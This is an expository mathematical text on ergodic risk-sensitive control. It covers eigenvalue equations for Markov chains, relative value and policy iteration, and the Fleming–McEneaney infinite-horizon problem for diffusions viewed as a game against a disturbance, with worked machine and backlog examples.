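The unknowns are the number $\lambda$ and the positive function $\psi$. Multiplying $\psi$ by a positive constant gives another solution with the same $\lambda$, so we can set $\psi=1$ in one reference state. The right-hand side is no longer linear in $\psi$, but it still preserves inequalities and scales with $\psi$. In *A Variational Formula for Risk-Sensitive Reward*, Anantharam and Borkar (2015) use the corresponding properties to extend the Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue to the nonlinear problem of maximising rewards.

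The main theorem for finite chains assumes that every state can reach every other under every stationary policy. The action sets may be infinite if they are compact and the costs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. Under these assumptions, the equation has a solution, with $\psi$ unique up to a constant factor, as Anugu, Pang and Sassone (2026) state in *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains*. The number $\lambda$ is the lowest achievable growth rate from every starting state, and a stationary policy is optimal if and only if it takes a minimising action in every state. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (2026) credits Vivek Borkar and Sean Meyn with the result that policies that use the history or randomise cannot do better than the best stationary policy.

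A short argument, in essence that of Hernández-Hernández and Marcus (1996) in *Risk Sensitive Control of Markov Processes in Countable State Space*, shows why a solution settles the matter. Whatever action the controller takes in state $x$, and for whatever reason, the equation gives

$$e^{\theta c(x,u)}\sum_y P(y\mid x,u)\,\psi(y)\ \ge\ e^{\theta\lambda}\psi(x).$$

Applying this at each of $T$ steps yields

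$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta\times\text{total cost}}\,\psi(x_T)\big]\ \ge\ e^{\theta\lambda T}\psi(x_0).$$

Since $\psi$ lies between two positive constants, its contribution vanishes as $T \to \infty$ when we take logarithms and divide by $\theta T$. No policy can therefore have a growth rate below $\lambda$. A policy that always takes a minimising action turns the inequalities into equalities, so its growth rate is $\lambda$.

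We can check the equation on the machine from the earlier examples, now running for ever with no return charge and with $\theta=0.5$. The solution is $\lambda=1.566$, with $\psi=1$ for a good machine and $\psi=3.377$ for a worn one. The left-hand side is therefore 2.188 for a good machine and 7.39 for a worn one.

| Machine | Run | Service | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | ½·1 + ½·3.377 = 2.188 | 7.39·1 = 7.39 | run, 2.188 |
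| worn | 2.72·3.377 = 9.18 | 7.39·1 = 7.39 | service, 7.39 |

Servicing the machine whenever it is worn is therefore optimal, as it was for the average cost. The growth rate of 1.566 a day exceeds the average of 4/3 because the number of services varies. The machine doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition, because a worn machine stays worn if it is never serviced. The condition guarantees that a solution exists, but the argument above works for any positive solution.

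### States the system leaves for good

A state is transient if the system eventually leaves it and never comes back. Transient states do not affect the long-run average, because one-off costs average out to zero, but they can affect the growth rate.

Suppose a system starts in a state that costs 1 per step. After each step it stays there with probability 0.5, and otherwise moves to a state that costs nothing and that it never leaves. The expected total cost is 2, so the average per step is 0. But the probability of staying throughout $T$ steps is $0.5^{T-1}$, and the exponential of the cost of such a run is $e^{\theta T}$. If $\theta>\log 2\approx0.69$, the exponential grows faster than the probability shrinks, and

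$$\Lambda(\theta)=\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\log 2}{\theta}\Big).$$

At $\theta=1$ the growth rate is 0.307. Over 100 steps, this figure depends on runs with a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and few designers would want such unlikely runs to determine their choice of policy.

The starting state now matters, since starting in the cost-free state gives a growth rate of 0. The states of a fixed chain fall into classes within which every state can reach every other. The largest eigenvalue among the classes a state can reach determines the growth rate from that state. Biswas and Borkar report that the starting state is irrelevant, whatever the costs are, exactly when the chain has a single class that it never leaves and always enters that class within some fixed number of steps. The example fails this condition because the time to enter the class has no upper limit, although its mean is only two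 steps.

The largest-eigenvalue rule also applies when the system can end up in any of several separate groups of states. Under the earlier policy, a single toss on the first day makes every day cost either 0 or 20. The policy's certainty equivalent at $\theta=0.001$ is 14.3 a day over 100 days and 19.3 a day over 1,000 days, and its growth rate is 20 for every positive $\theta$. The average cost is 10 a day, so the growth rate does not approach the average cost as $\theta$ tends to zero, whereas it does when all states communicate.

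The transient example also contradicts a published theorem by Hernández-Hernández and Marcus, which states that the eigenvalue equation has a bounded solution for any risk parameter if the expected time to reach some fixed state is bounded over all starting states and stationary policies. The chain satisfies this condition because the expected time to reach the cost-free state is at most two steps. In that state the equation forces $\lambda=0$. In the costly state, it then requires $\psi\,(1-\tfrac12e^\theta)$ to be positive, which is impossible for $\theta\ge\log2$. Their proof uses the expected time under the original probabilities where it needs the expected time under the reweighted ones, which can be much longer. Biswas and Borkar cite a later theorem that adds the requirement that $\theta$ be small. For this chain, it guarantees a solution only up to $\theta\approx0.068$, about a tenth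 of the true limit.

Murthy and colleagues suggest mixing into the model a small probability $\epsilon$ of jumping to any state, so that all states communicate, and estimate that the resulting loss is of order $\epsilon$. But this can change the growth rate for particular starting states. If the chain has even a tiny chance of returning from the cost-free state to the costly one, the cost-free state's growth rate at $\theta=1$ jumps from 0 to about 0.307.

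### Two ways to discount

Discounting would make early costs matter again, but the effective risk parameter then shrinks with time, so the best policy need not be stationary. Let $U(\theta,x)$ be the lowest average of $\exp(\theta\sum_t\beta^t c(x_t,u_t))$ from state $x$. After one step, the remaining costs carry an extra factor $\beta$, so

$$U(\theta,x)=\min_u\ e^{\theta c(x,u)}\sum_y P(y\mid x,u)\,U(\beta\theta,y).$$

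The equation links the value at $\theta$ to values at $\beta\theta$, then $\beta^2\theta$, and so on. Suppose an operator chooses at every step between the earlier options S (a sure 12) and R (usually 10, rarely 1,000), with $\theta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.99$. The preference switches from S to R when the risk parameter falls to about 0.0013, so the best policy takes S for roughly the first 200 steps and R ever after, even though the options stay the same.

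Nor does the growth rate reappear as discounting fades. Menaldi and Robin (2005), in *Remarks on Risk-Sensitive Control Problems*, study the continuous-time version, with discount factor $e^{-\alpha t}$, for diffusions in a periodic environment. They prove that $\alpha$ times the optimal discounted certainty equivalent tends to

$$\frac1\theta\int_0^\theta \Lambda(r)\,dr$$

as $\alpha\to0$, where $\Lambda(r)$ is the best growth rate at parameter $r$. The limit is thus an average of growth rates over all risk parameters from 0 to $\theta$. The reason is that the effective parameter $\theta e^{-\alpha t}$ falls so slowly that the process has time to settle at each level on the way down. The same reasoning gives about 0.715 for chain B at $\theta=1$, compared with a growth rate of 0.906.

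An alternative is to discount the value at each step of the recursion, before taking the certainty equivalent:

$$V(x)=\min_u\Big[\,c(x,u)+\frac1\theta\log\sum_yP(y\mid x,u)\,e^{\theta\beta V(y)}\Big].$$

The same $\theta$ appears at every step, so a stationary policy is optimal. Hernández-Hernández and Marcus interpret the recursion as a discounted game in which an opponent chooses the transition probabilities and is penalized for departing from the model. They also show that $(1-\beta)V(x)$ tends to the optimal growth rate as $\beta\to1$ whenever the undiscounted equation has a bounded solution.

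Unlike the exponential of the discounted total, the nested recursion depends on when the operator learns what a cost will be. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the operator pays 0 or 10 two steps from now, with $\theta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.9$. The exponential of the discounted total gives a certainty equivalent of 6.75 regardless of when the coin is tossed. The nested recursion gives 6.75 if the operator learns the result one step before paying, and 6.87 if the operator learns it only on paying. A designer who wants both discounting and a stationary policy must accept this dependence on timing.

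### Computing the solution

A designer who knows the transition probabilities and costs can solve the eigenvalue equation by repeated substitution. *On the relative value iteration with a risk-sensitive criterion* (2019) likens the method to power iteration, the standard way of finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue by multiplying a vector by the matrix again and again. The values would soon become enormous, so relative value iteration rescales them at every step:

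1. Start with any positive function $\psi$ and choose a reference state.
2. Compute the right-hand side of the eigenvalue equation for every state.
3. Take the logarithm of the result in the reference state and divide it by $\theta$. This is the new estimate of $\lambda$.
4. Divide all the results by the one in the reference state to get the new $\psi$, and return to step 2.

For the machine at $\theta=0.5$, starting from $\psi=1$ everywhere with "good" as the reference state, the estimates of $\lambda$ are 0, 1.24, 1.82, 1.37, 1.72 and 1.45. They alternate around the limit, 1.566, and the error eventually shrinks by about 23% per round. The best action for a worn machine settles much sooner, by the third round.

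The method can fail when the chain is periodic. If a system alternates between a state that costs 0 and one that costs 1, the growth rate is ½, but the estimates from a constant start keep switching between 0 and 1. Replacing each policy's matrix $M$ with $(1-\kappa)M+\kappa I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $0<\kappa<1$, fixes this. The new matrix describes a modified system that can stay in its current state at any step. It has the same eigenvectors as $M$, and $\rho$ becomes $(1-\kappa)\rho+\kappa$, from which the designer can recover $\rho$. Biswas and Borkar report that value iteration on the modified system converges whenever the original equation has a positive solution, so the fix also works for the machine.

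Policy iteration instead improves a complete policy in each round. It computes the current policy's eigenvalue $\rho$ and eigenvector $\psi$, then chooses in every state the action that minimises the right-hand side of the equation with that $\psi$. If $M'$ is the matrix of the new policy, then $M'\psi\le\rho\psi$, and repeated multiplication gives $(M')^T\psi\le\rho^T\psi$, so the growth rate cannot rise. If there are finitely many states and actions, and all states communicate under every stationary policy, the growth rate falls strictly in each round until it reaches the optimum, so the method stops after finitely many rounds. In the machine example, the policy of never servicing has a growth rate of 2, and one round of improvement changes it to servicing when worn, which is optimal.

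Each round of policy iteration requires solving an eigenvalue problem exactly. Murthy and colleagues prove that modified policy iteration also converges. It applies the current policy's matrix a limited number of times instead of finding its exact eigenvector, and rescales the values to keep them bounded. In their simulations, it took less computation than value iteration or policy iteration.

Anugu and colleagues use the return cycles described above to build a different algorithm. It keeps a running guess of $\lambda$, subtracts that guess from the cost at each step, and estimates the average exponential of the sum over one return to the reference state. An average above 1 means that the guess is too low, so the algorithm raises it. If the average is below 1, the algorithm lowers the guess. They prove that the errors shrink geometrically if every state can reach every other under every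 stationary policy, even if the system can never stay in the same state for two steps in a row. The first guess must lie between the optimal growth rate and the highest running cost, which is easy to arrange because the growth rate of any stationary policy will do. The adjustments must also be small enough. In their experiments, large adjustments made faster progress but did not always converge, while very small ones converged slowly. On a queue whose operator chooses how hard to work, a variant that uses each updated value immediately did particularly well when $\theta$ was large.

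## Fleming and McEneaney's infinite-horizon problem for diffusions

Fleming and McEneaney extended the growth rate from finite chains to diffusions, where the eigenvalue equation becomes a differential equation. Their main paper on the subject, *Risk Sensitive Control on an Infinite Time Horizon*, appeared in a journal of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics in 1995. In *Asymptotics for the Principal Eigenvalue and Eigenfunction of a Nearly First-Order Operator*, Fleming and Sheu (1997) restate the 1995 paper's problem and main results, and trace the approach to several papers, including a 1992 conference paper by Fleming and McEneaney. Control engineers at the time designed against disturbances in two separate ways, either modelling them as random noise or treating them as unknown inputs without assigning them probabilities. In *Final Technical Report*, a summary of research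 done under a US Air Force grant, Fleming and Kushner describe risk-sensitive control as a link between the two.

### The problem and its scaling

The state is a diffusion with small noise, $dx=f(x,u)\,dt+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma(x)\,dw$, and the controller observes it at all times. In Fleming and Sheu's restatement $\sigma$ is the identity matrix, so the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point. The controller looks for a stationary policy that minimises

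$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\,\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\log\mathbb{E}\exp\Big[\frac{\mu}{\varepsilon}\int_0^T c(x_t,u_t)\,dt\Big],\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{\gamma^2}.$$

This is the growth rate $\Lambda(\theta)$ with $\theta=\mu/\varepsilon=1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$. The attenuation level $\gamma$ sets the penalty on disturbances in an equivalent game. Fleming's 2006 choice of $\theta=1/\varepsilon^2$, with the noise scaled by $\varepsilon$, corresponds to $\gamma=1$.

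With $\gamma=1.25$ and $\varepsilon=0.16$, the risk parameter $\theta$ is 4. If the noise intensity halves and $\gamma$ stays the same, $\theta$ doubles to 8. The controller's risk aversion rises in inverse proportion to the noise intensity, so the noise continues to influence the criterion however weak it gets. If $\theta$ stays the same instead, $\gamma$ grows as the noise weakens, and the influence fades. Fleming and Sheu analyze the case of fixed $\theta$ for a class of systems with a resting point where the cost is zero. As the noise weakens, the optimal growth rate divided by $\varepsilon$ tends to a constant that does not depend on $\theta$, so risk aversion has no effect to first order.

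### The logarithmic transformation

Let $\varphi(T,x)$ be the lowest achievable value of $\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\theta\int_0^T c\,dt)\big]$ starting from $x$. As in discrete time, the controller can split off a first short interval of length $h$. The cost of that interval contributes a factor of about $1+\theta c h$, and the movement of the state changes the average of $\varphi$ through its first and second derivatives:

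$$\varphi(T,x)\approx\min_u\,(1+\theta c h)\Big(\varphi+h\Big[f\cdot D\varphi+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(a\,D^2\varphi)\Big]\Big).$$

On the right, $\varphi$ and its derivatives have the arguments $T-h$ and $x$. The vector $D\varphi$ is the gradient, $D^2\varphi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $a$ stands for $\sigma\sigma^{\mathsf T}$, and "tr" adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In one dimension the last term is just $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sigma^2\varphi''$. Subtracting $\varphi(T-h,x)$, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ shrink gives

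$$\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial T}=\min_u\Big[\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(a\,D^2\varphi)+f\cdot D\varphi+\theta c\,\varphi\Big].$$

As in a finite chain, the natural guess is $\varphi\approx e^{\theta\Lambda T}\psi(x)$ with $\psi$ positive, and substituting it removes time from the equation:

$$\theta\Lambda\,\psi=\min_u\Big[\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(a\,D^2\psi)+f\cdot D\psi+\theta c\,\psi\Big].$$

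Fixing the policy removes the minimum and makes the equation linear in $\psi$. The equation is then an ordinary eigenvalue problem, with a differential operator in place of the matrix $M$.

To return to units of cost, write $W=\frac1\theta\log\psi$, so that $\psi=e^{\theta W}$. The derivatives are

$$D\psi=\theta\psi\,DW,\qquad D^2\psi=\theta\psi\,\big(D^2W+\theta\,DW\,DW^{\mathsf T}\big).$$

The second derivative of an exponential produces a product of first derivatives, and this is where a new term comes from. Dividing the equation by $\theta\psi$, which is positive, and using $\varepsilon\theta=1/\gamma^2$ leads to

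$$\Lambda=\min_u\Big[\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(a\,D^2W)+f\cdot DW+\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\,a\,DW\cdot DW+c(x,u)\Big].$$

This ergodic HJB equation for exponential cost is the central equation of the theory. It differs from the HJB equation for the ordinary long-run average only in its third term, which vanishes as $\gamma\to\infty$.

The extra term penalizes variance. Over a short interval $h$, the noise moves $W$ by a normally distributed amount with variance $\varepsilon\,(a\,DW\cdot DW)\,h$. This raises the certainty equivalent by $\theta/2$ times that variance, or $\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}(a\,DW\cdot DW)\,h$. The penalty applies at every instant and is largest where $W$ is steep, meaning that a small displacement would greatly change the prospects. Applying mean plus variance to each instant separately reproduces the exponential criterion, although mean plus variance fails as a criterion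 for the total cost.

The control $u$ appears only in $f\cdot DW$ and $c$, as in the risk-neutral equation. A risk-averse controller therefore uses the same formula to pick an action from the gradient $DW$, but the gradient changes with $\gamma$.

### A game against a disturbance

The squared gradient is also the result of a maximisation. For any vector $p$,

$$\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\,|\sigma^{\mathsf T}p|^2=\max_v\Big[\sigma v\cdot p-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}|v|^2\Big],$$

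because the bracket is a downward parabola in $v$ whose peak is at $v=\sigma^{\mathsf T}p/\gamma^2$. With $p=DW$, the central equation becomes

$$\Lambda=\min_u\max_v\Big[\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(a\,D^2W)+\big(f(x,u)+\sigma v\big)\cdot DW+c(x,u)-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}|v|^2\Big].$$

An equation of this kind, with one player minimising and another maximising, is called an Isaacs equation. It belongs to a game in which the state moves according to

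$$dx=\big(f(x,u)+\sigma(x)v\big)\,dt+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma(x)\,dw,$$

and the payoff is the long-run average of $c-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}|v|^2$. The controller chooses $u$ to make the payoff small. An opponent chooses the disturbance $v$ to make it large and pays $\frac{\gamma^2}{2}|v|^2$ per unit of time for doing so. The disturbance enters through the same matrix $\sigma$ as the noise, so the opponent can push only in directions in which the noise already acts. The players judge the game by its ordinary average, with no exponential. The original noise is still present, and it disappears only in the limit $\varepsilon\to0$.

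When $\gamma$ is large, the penalty $\gamma^2$ on disturbances keeps the opponent's best disturbance close to zero, so the controller can almost ignore the opponent. As $\gamma$ falls, the controller has to plan against stronger disturbances.

Fleming points out, for the finite horizon, that the order of moves can matter if the controller can influence the noise. Suppose $\gamma=1$ and the controller chooses only whether the noise coefficient is $+1$ or $-1$. The choice makes no difference to the diffusion, because Brownian motion is symmetric, but it matters in the game. If the opponent commits to $v$ first, the controller picks the sign that turns the push around, so the opponent does best by not pushing. If the controller moves first, the opponent gains $\frac12p^2$. The exponential criterion corresponds to the second case, in which the opponent has the advantage of knowing $u$. When $\sigma$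 does not depend on $u$, as in the central equation, the controller's and opponent's terms are separate, so the order makes no difference.

Investors are a common example of controllers whose choices affect the noise they face. Biswas and Borkar list portfolio choice among the applications and note that exponential criteria arise naturally because returns compound. Wealth is the exponential of the accumulated log return, so minimising the average of wealth to the power $-\theta$ is risk-sensitive control with the log return counted as a negative cost. Suppose a stock returns 4 percentage points a year more than a safe asset on average, with a volatility of 20%. Holding a fraction $u$ in the stock adds $0.04u-0.02u^2$ a year to the expected log return and gives the log return a variance of $0.04u^2$ a year. The best fraction is $1/(1+\theta)$, which is nearly everything for $\theta$ close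 to zero, half at $\theta=1$ and a quarter at $\theta=3$.

### When control and disturbance pull on the same gradient

Fleming and Sheu examine a special case in which the contest between the players has a simple outcome. The controller adds a push $bu$ to a drift $g(x)$ and pays $\frac12|u|^2$ for it, on top of a cost $l(x)$ that depends only on the state. With $\sigma$ the identity, the controller's best action is $u=-b\,DW$ and the opponent's is $v=DW/\gamma^2$. The two push in exactly opposite directions, and the equation keeps only the difference in their strengths:

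$$\Lambda=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\Delta W+g\cdot DW+l+\frac12\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma^2}-b^2\Big)|DW|^2,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the sum of the unmixed second derivatives.

If $b^2 > 1/\gamma^2$, this is the equation for a risk-neutral controller with control strength $\sqrt{b^2-1/\gamma^2}$ instead of $b$. With $b=1$ and $\gamma=1.25$, the strength falls from 1 to 0.6. Risk aversion therefore affects the growth rate in the same way that weaker controls would affect the average cost. If $1/\gamma^2=b^2$, the quadratic terms cancel, and $\Lambda$ equals the long-run average of $l$ in a system with no control. If $1/\gamma^2 > b^2$, the equation describes an uncontrolled system with a risk-averse evaluation.

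A backlog of work makes a concrete example. Let $x$ be the backlog relative to its usual level, which it approaches at 50% an hour if left alone, so $g(x)=-x/2$. Each unit of backlog costs 1 an hour, and a backlog below the usual level counts as a saving, so $l(x)=x$. Trying $W=px$, which has no second derivative, gives

$$\Lambda=-\frac{px}{2}+x+\frac12\Big(\frac1{\gamma^2}-b^2\Big)p^2.$$

The terms with $x$ have to cancel, so $p=2$ and $\Lambda=2(1/\gamma^2-b^2)$. The table takes $\varepsilon=0.16$.

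| | No control, risk-neutral | No control, γ = 1.25 | b = 1, risk-neutral | b = 1, γ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk parameter θ | → 0 | 4 | → 0 | 4 |
| Control u | none | none | −2 | −2 |
| Disturbance v | 0 | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Growth rate Λ | 0 | 1.28 | −2 | −0.72 |

In the last column, the control and the disturbance keep the average backlog at $-1.44$. The payoff adds 2 per hour for the controller's effort and subtracts 1.28 for the opponent's, giving $-1.44+2-1.28=-0.72$, which matches the formula. The control is the same with and without risk aversion because the cost is linear, so the noise adds the same uncertainty whatever the controller does.

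### Asymptotic flatness

These calculations took a solution for granted. To prove that one exists, mathematicians need to know that $W$ does not become infinitely steep, since $W$ determines both players' actions through its gradient. A condition called asymptotic flatness provides such a bound. For constant $\sigma$ it requires a number $k>0$ such that, for all pairs of states and every action,

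$$(x-y)\cdot\big(f(x,u)-f(y,u)\big)\le-k\,|x-y|^2 .$$

Take two copies of the system that start at different points and receive the same noise, the same control and the same disturbance. The noise and the disturbance cancel in the difference between them, and the condition makes the squared distance shrink at a rate of at least $2k$. Hence

$$|x_t-y_t|\le e^{-kt}\,|x_0-y_0| .$$

In the backlog example $k=0.5$, so two copies that start 10 units apart are less than 0.07 apart after ten hours. Brownian motion without a drift fails the condition, because two copies with the same noise stay the same distance apart. A system with two stable resting points also fails, because the copies can settle at different points. If $\sigma$ varies with the state, the noise no longer cancels completely, and the condition has to account for what remains.

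To see what this does to $W$, consider a version of the game in which both the cost and the opponent's payments are discounted at a rate $\rho$. Let $W_\rho(x)$ be its value from the starting point $x$, and suppose that the running cost changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. For two copies that receive the same inputs, the opponent's payments are identical and the running costs differ by at most $Ke^{-kt}|x-y|$ at time $t$. Their discounted totals therefore differ by at most

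$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,K e^{-kt}\,|x-y|\,dt=\frac{K}{k+\rho}\,|x-y| .$$

This holds for every choice of inputs, so it also holds for the value when both players choose well. The slope of $W_\rho$ is therefore at most $K/k$. In the backlog example, $K/k$ and the slope of $W$ are both 2, so no smaller bound holds in general.

The bound $K/k$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ or $\rho$, so one can let $\rho \to 0$ to remove the discount and then let $\varepsilon \to 0$ to remove the noise. The bound also limits the opponent's best disturbance, $\sigma^{\mathsf T}DW/\gamma^2$, to at most $K/(k\gamma^2)$ times the size of $\sigma$, so forbidding larger disturbances changes nothing. This matters because theorems about games usually require each player to choose from a bounded set. In their special case, Fleming and Sheu treat the controller the same way, imposing an artificial limit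 on $u$ that is high enough that the best action never reaches it.

When no such bound is available in advance, mathematicians can cap the disturbance at some size, solve the capped game and then raise the cap. *Ergodic Risk Sensitive Control of Diffusions under a General Structural Hypothesis* (2025) uses this method. The growth rate in the capped games never falls as the cap rises, because a higher cap only gives the opponent more choice.

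Fleming and Sheu also weaken the flatness condition for systems without control. They require contraction only outside some bounded region, which admits a system with several resting points, but they assume that the cost and its first two derivatives are bounded. Their proof tracks the squared gradient of $W_\rho$ along a path of the system with the best disturbance added. Outside the region the contraction reduces it, so its largest value depends on the slope of the cost and on how steep $W_\rho$ is inside. For the inside, they rearrange the equation to

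$$\tfrac12|DW_\rho|^2=\rho W_\rho-l-g\cdot DW_\rho-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\Delta W_\rho ,$$

with $\gamma$ absorbed into the scale of the cost. An upper limit on $-\Delta W_\rho$ is then enough to keep the gradient bounded, and they obtain one by differentiating the equation twice. The resulting bound is again independent of both $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$.

### From discounted games to the long-run average

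The value of the discounted game satisfies the Isaacs equation with $\rho W_\rho(x)$ in place of $\Lambda$. For a bounded cost, the undiscounted equation follows from the discounted one in four steps.

1. The number $\rho W_\rho(x)$ lies between the lowest and the highest running cost. The opponent can always choose $v=0$, which secures at least the lowest, and payments for disturbances only reduce the payoff.
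2. As $\rho$ falls, $W_\rho$ itself usually grows without limit, since it adds up costs over an ever longer period. The difference $W_\rho(x)-W_\rho(0)$ does not, because the slope bound keeps it below $K|x|/k$ in size.
3. A family of functions with a common slope bound always contains a sequence that converges on every bounded region. One can therefore choose discount rates tending to zero for which the difference converges to a function $W$ and $\rho W_\rho(0)$ converges to a number $\Lambda$.
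4. The difference between $\rho W_\rho(x)$ and $\rho W_\rho(0)$ is at most $\rho K|x|/k$, which tends to zero. The number $\Lambda$ is therefore the same for every starting point, and in the limit the discounted equation becomes the central equation.

In the controlled backlog example with $\gamma=1.25$, the discounted game has slope $1/(0.5+\rho)$ and $\rho W_\rho(0)=-0.18/(0.5+\rho)^2$. The value of $\rho W_\rho(0)$ is $-0.50$ at $\rho=0.1$ and $-0.69$ at $\rho=0.01$, and it tends to $-0.72$ as $\rho\to0$.

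The discount applies to the game's payoff while $\gamma$ stays fixed, as in the nested recursion for finite chains. Discounting the cost inside the exponential would instead give, in the limit, the average of growth rates that Menaldi and Robin found for periodic systems. For the uncontrolled backlog, where the growth rate is proportional to $\theta$, that average is 0.64, half the actual growth rate of 1.28.

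Fleming and Sheu report that the 1995 paper proves the central equation has a solution, with $\Lambda$ and the gradient of $W$ uniformly bounded, when the controller chooses from a compact set and the drift and cost meet suitable conditions. They also quote its explicit bounds for their special case. If $l$ is nonnegative, $\Lambda$ lies between 0 and the largest value of $l$, and the gradient is at most $K/k$. They assume that $l$ is bounded, but acknowledge that applications need costs that grow quadratically, which require separate theorems. *Numerical methods for infinite horizon risk sensitive stochastic control* (Fleming and Yang, 1994) studies how to compute solutions for controllers that observe the state, again with an Isaacs equation.

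Arapostathis, Borkar and Kumar (2012), in *Relative Value Iteration for Stochastic Differential Games*, pass from discounted to average payoffs for a broad class of games. Both players choose from compact sets, the noise acts in every direction, and the payoff may be unbounded. They first solve the discounted equation inside a ball, with the value set to zero on its surface, then expand the ball to the whole space, and finally let the discount rate go to zero. Instead of asymptotic flatness, they assume uniform stability: whatever the players do, the system returns from far away quickly enough relative to the payoff's growth.

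They also explain why this requirement has to cover every pair of strategies. With a single controller, a theorem can allow unstable policies if instability has a high cost, since a controller who minimises cost will avoid them. This argument fails in a game because the opponent tries to maximise the same cost. Risk-sensitive control has the same difficulty through its equivalent game, since a system that is stable under its own noise may be unstable under the disturbance that the opponent would choose. For risk-sensitive problems, Arapostathis and colleagues return to asymptotic flatness and prove that a continuous-time form of relative value iteration converges under it.

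Their results require noise in every direction, which many mechanical systems lack. A gust, for example, changes an aircraft's velocity directly but its position only through the velocity. Without such noise, the function $W$ may have kinks and solve the equation only in the viscosity sense. A continuous function $W$ is a viscosity solution if putting a smooth function's derivatives into the right-hand side of the equation gives at least $\Lambda$ wherever the smooth function touches $W$ from above, and at most $\Lambda$ wherever it touches $W$ from below.

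Asymptotic flatness also helps here, because the argument with two copies does not use the strength of the noise. *Small noise perturbations of stochastic ergodic control problems* (2024) treats the ordinary average cost under this condition, without requiring noise in every direction, and obtains a viscosity solution with a bounded slope. When the noise does act in every direction, taking a minimising action in every state is optimal, but the paper notes that nobody knows whether this remains true otherwise. A solution of the equation may therefore give the right cost without giving a policy that achieves it.

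### Why a solution gives the optimal growth rate

For finite chains, the proof that no policy can beat the solution used the fact that $\psi$ lies between two positive constants. For a diffusion, $\psi$ usually isn't bounded this way, because $W$ can grow with the distance from the origin. The argument still works if the state rarely goes far from the origin, which is convenient to show using the game.

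Suppose that $W$ is smooth with a bounded gradient, and let the controller follow any policy at all, including one that uses the whole history. By the central equation, whatever action the controller takes,

$$c\ \ge\ \Lambda-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(a\,D^2W)-f\cdot DW-\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\,a\,DW\cdot DW .$$

Integrating this along a path gives a lower bound for the total cost. The drift terms add up to the change in $W$ between the start and the end of the path, apart from a random term that depends on the noise. Multiplying by $\theta$ and taking the exponential turns the random term and the squared gradient into the factor by which the probability of a path changes when someone adds the disturbance $v=\sigma^{\mathsf T}DW/\gamma^2$ to the system. The result is

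$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\theta\int_0^Tc\,dt}\Big]\ \ge\ e^{\theta\Lambda T}\,e^{\theta W(x_0)}\;\mathbb{E}^{v}\Big[e^{-\theta W(x_T)}\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}^v$ is the average for the system with the disturbance added. For a policy that takes a minimising action in every state, the two sides are equal.

Only the last factor remains to be bounded. It is at least $\exp(-\theta\,\mathbb{E}^v[W(x_T)])$, because the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average. $W$ grows at most linearly with distance, so this lower bound stays away from zero as long as the disturbed system's average distance from the origin remains bounded. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\theta T$ then shows that no policy has a growth rate below $\Lambda$. For the minimising policy, the factor must also not grow exponentially. Fleming and Sheu prove the required estimate in the uncontrolled case.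 They show that for every constant $c_1$, the average of $e^{c_1|x_t|}$ stays bounded over time, with or without the disturbance. When the running cost is bounded, they use this estimate to show that $\psi$ grows no faster than a power of $|x|$, and hence $W$ no faster than a logarithm.

The disturbed system has the same role here as the twisted kernel in a finite chain. In the controlled backlog example, the backlog averages $-4$ over a typical long run, but $-1.44$ in the runs that determine the growth rate at $\theta=4$.

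### Reaching the game through large deviations

The game can also be derived without a differential equation for $W$. Over a long time $T$, a stable diffusion under a fixed policy normally spends a predictable share of its time in each region. The probability that the shares look like some other distribution $\nu$ falls roughly as $e^{-T I(\nu)}$, where the rate function $I(\nu)$ measures how unusual $\nu$ is. Runs of this kind have a total cost of about $T\int c\,d\nu$, so they contribute about $\exp\big(T[\theta\int c\,d\nu-I(\nu)]\big)$ to the average exponential. Over a long horizon the largest contribution dominates, which gives

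$$\Lambda=\sup_\nu\Big\{\int c\,d\nu-\frac1\theta I(\nu)\Big\}.$$

Fleming and Sheu quote this formula from Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan's work of the 1970s. They credit the control interpretation of the eigenvalue to a 1977 paper by C. J. Holland on the Schrödinger equation.

Suppose a disturbance $v$ makes $\nu$ the system's long-run distribution. For a diffusion with noise in every direction, $I(\nu)$ is the smallest average of $|v|^2/(2\varepsilon)$ that such a disturbance can have. Dividing by $\theta$ turns $|v|^2/(2\varepsilon)$ into $\frac{\gamma^2}{2}|v|^2$, which is the opponent's penalty. For the uncontrolled backlog at $\gamma=1.25$, moving the average from 0 to $m$ takes a constant disturbance of $m/2$ and incurs a penalty of about $0.195m^2$ an hour. The net gain is largest at $m=2.56$, where it is 1.28, the same as the growth rate in the table.

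When the drift is the downhill slope of some function $U$, so that $g=-DU$, and $\sigma$ is the identity, the rate function has an explicit form. The undisturbed system then spends its time in proportion to a weight $m(x)=e^{-2U(x)/\varepsilon}$, and any other distribution can be written as $q(x)^2m(x)$. Fleming and Sheu's version of the formula becomes, in the present scaling,

$$\Lambda=\sup_{q}\int\Big(c\,q^2-\frac{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}{2}\,|Dq|^2\Big)\,m\,dx,\qquad\text{with }\int q^2m\,dx=1 .$$

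Any trial function $q$ that satisfies the constraint gives a lower bound on the growth rate, so a designer can show that a policy is too risky without solving the eigenvalue problem.

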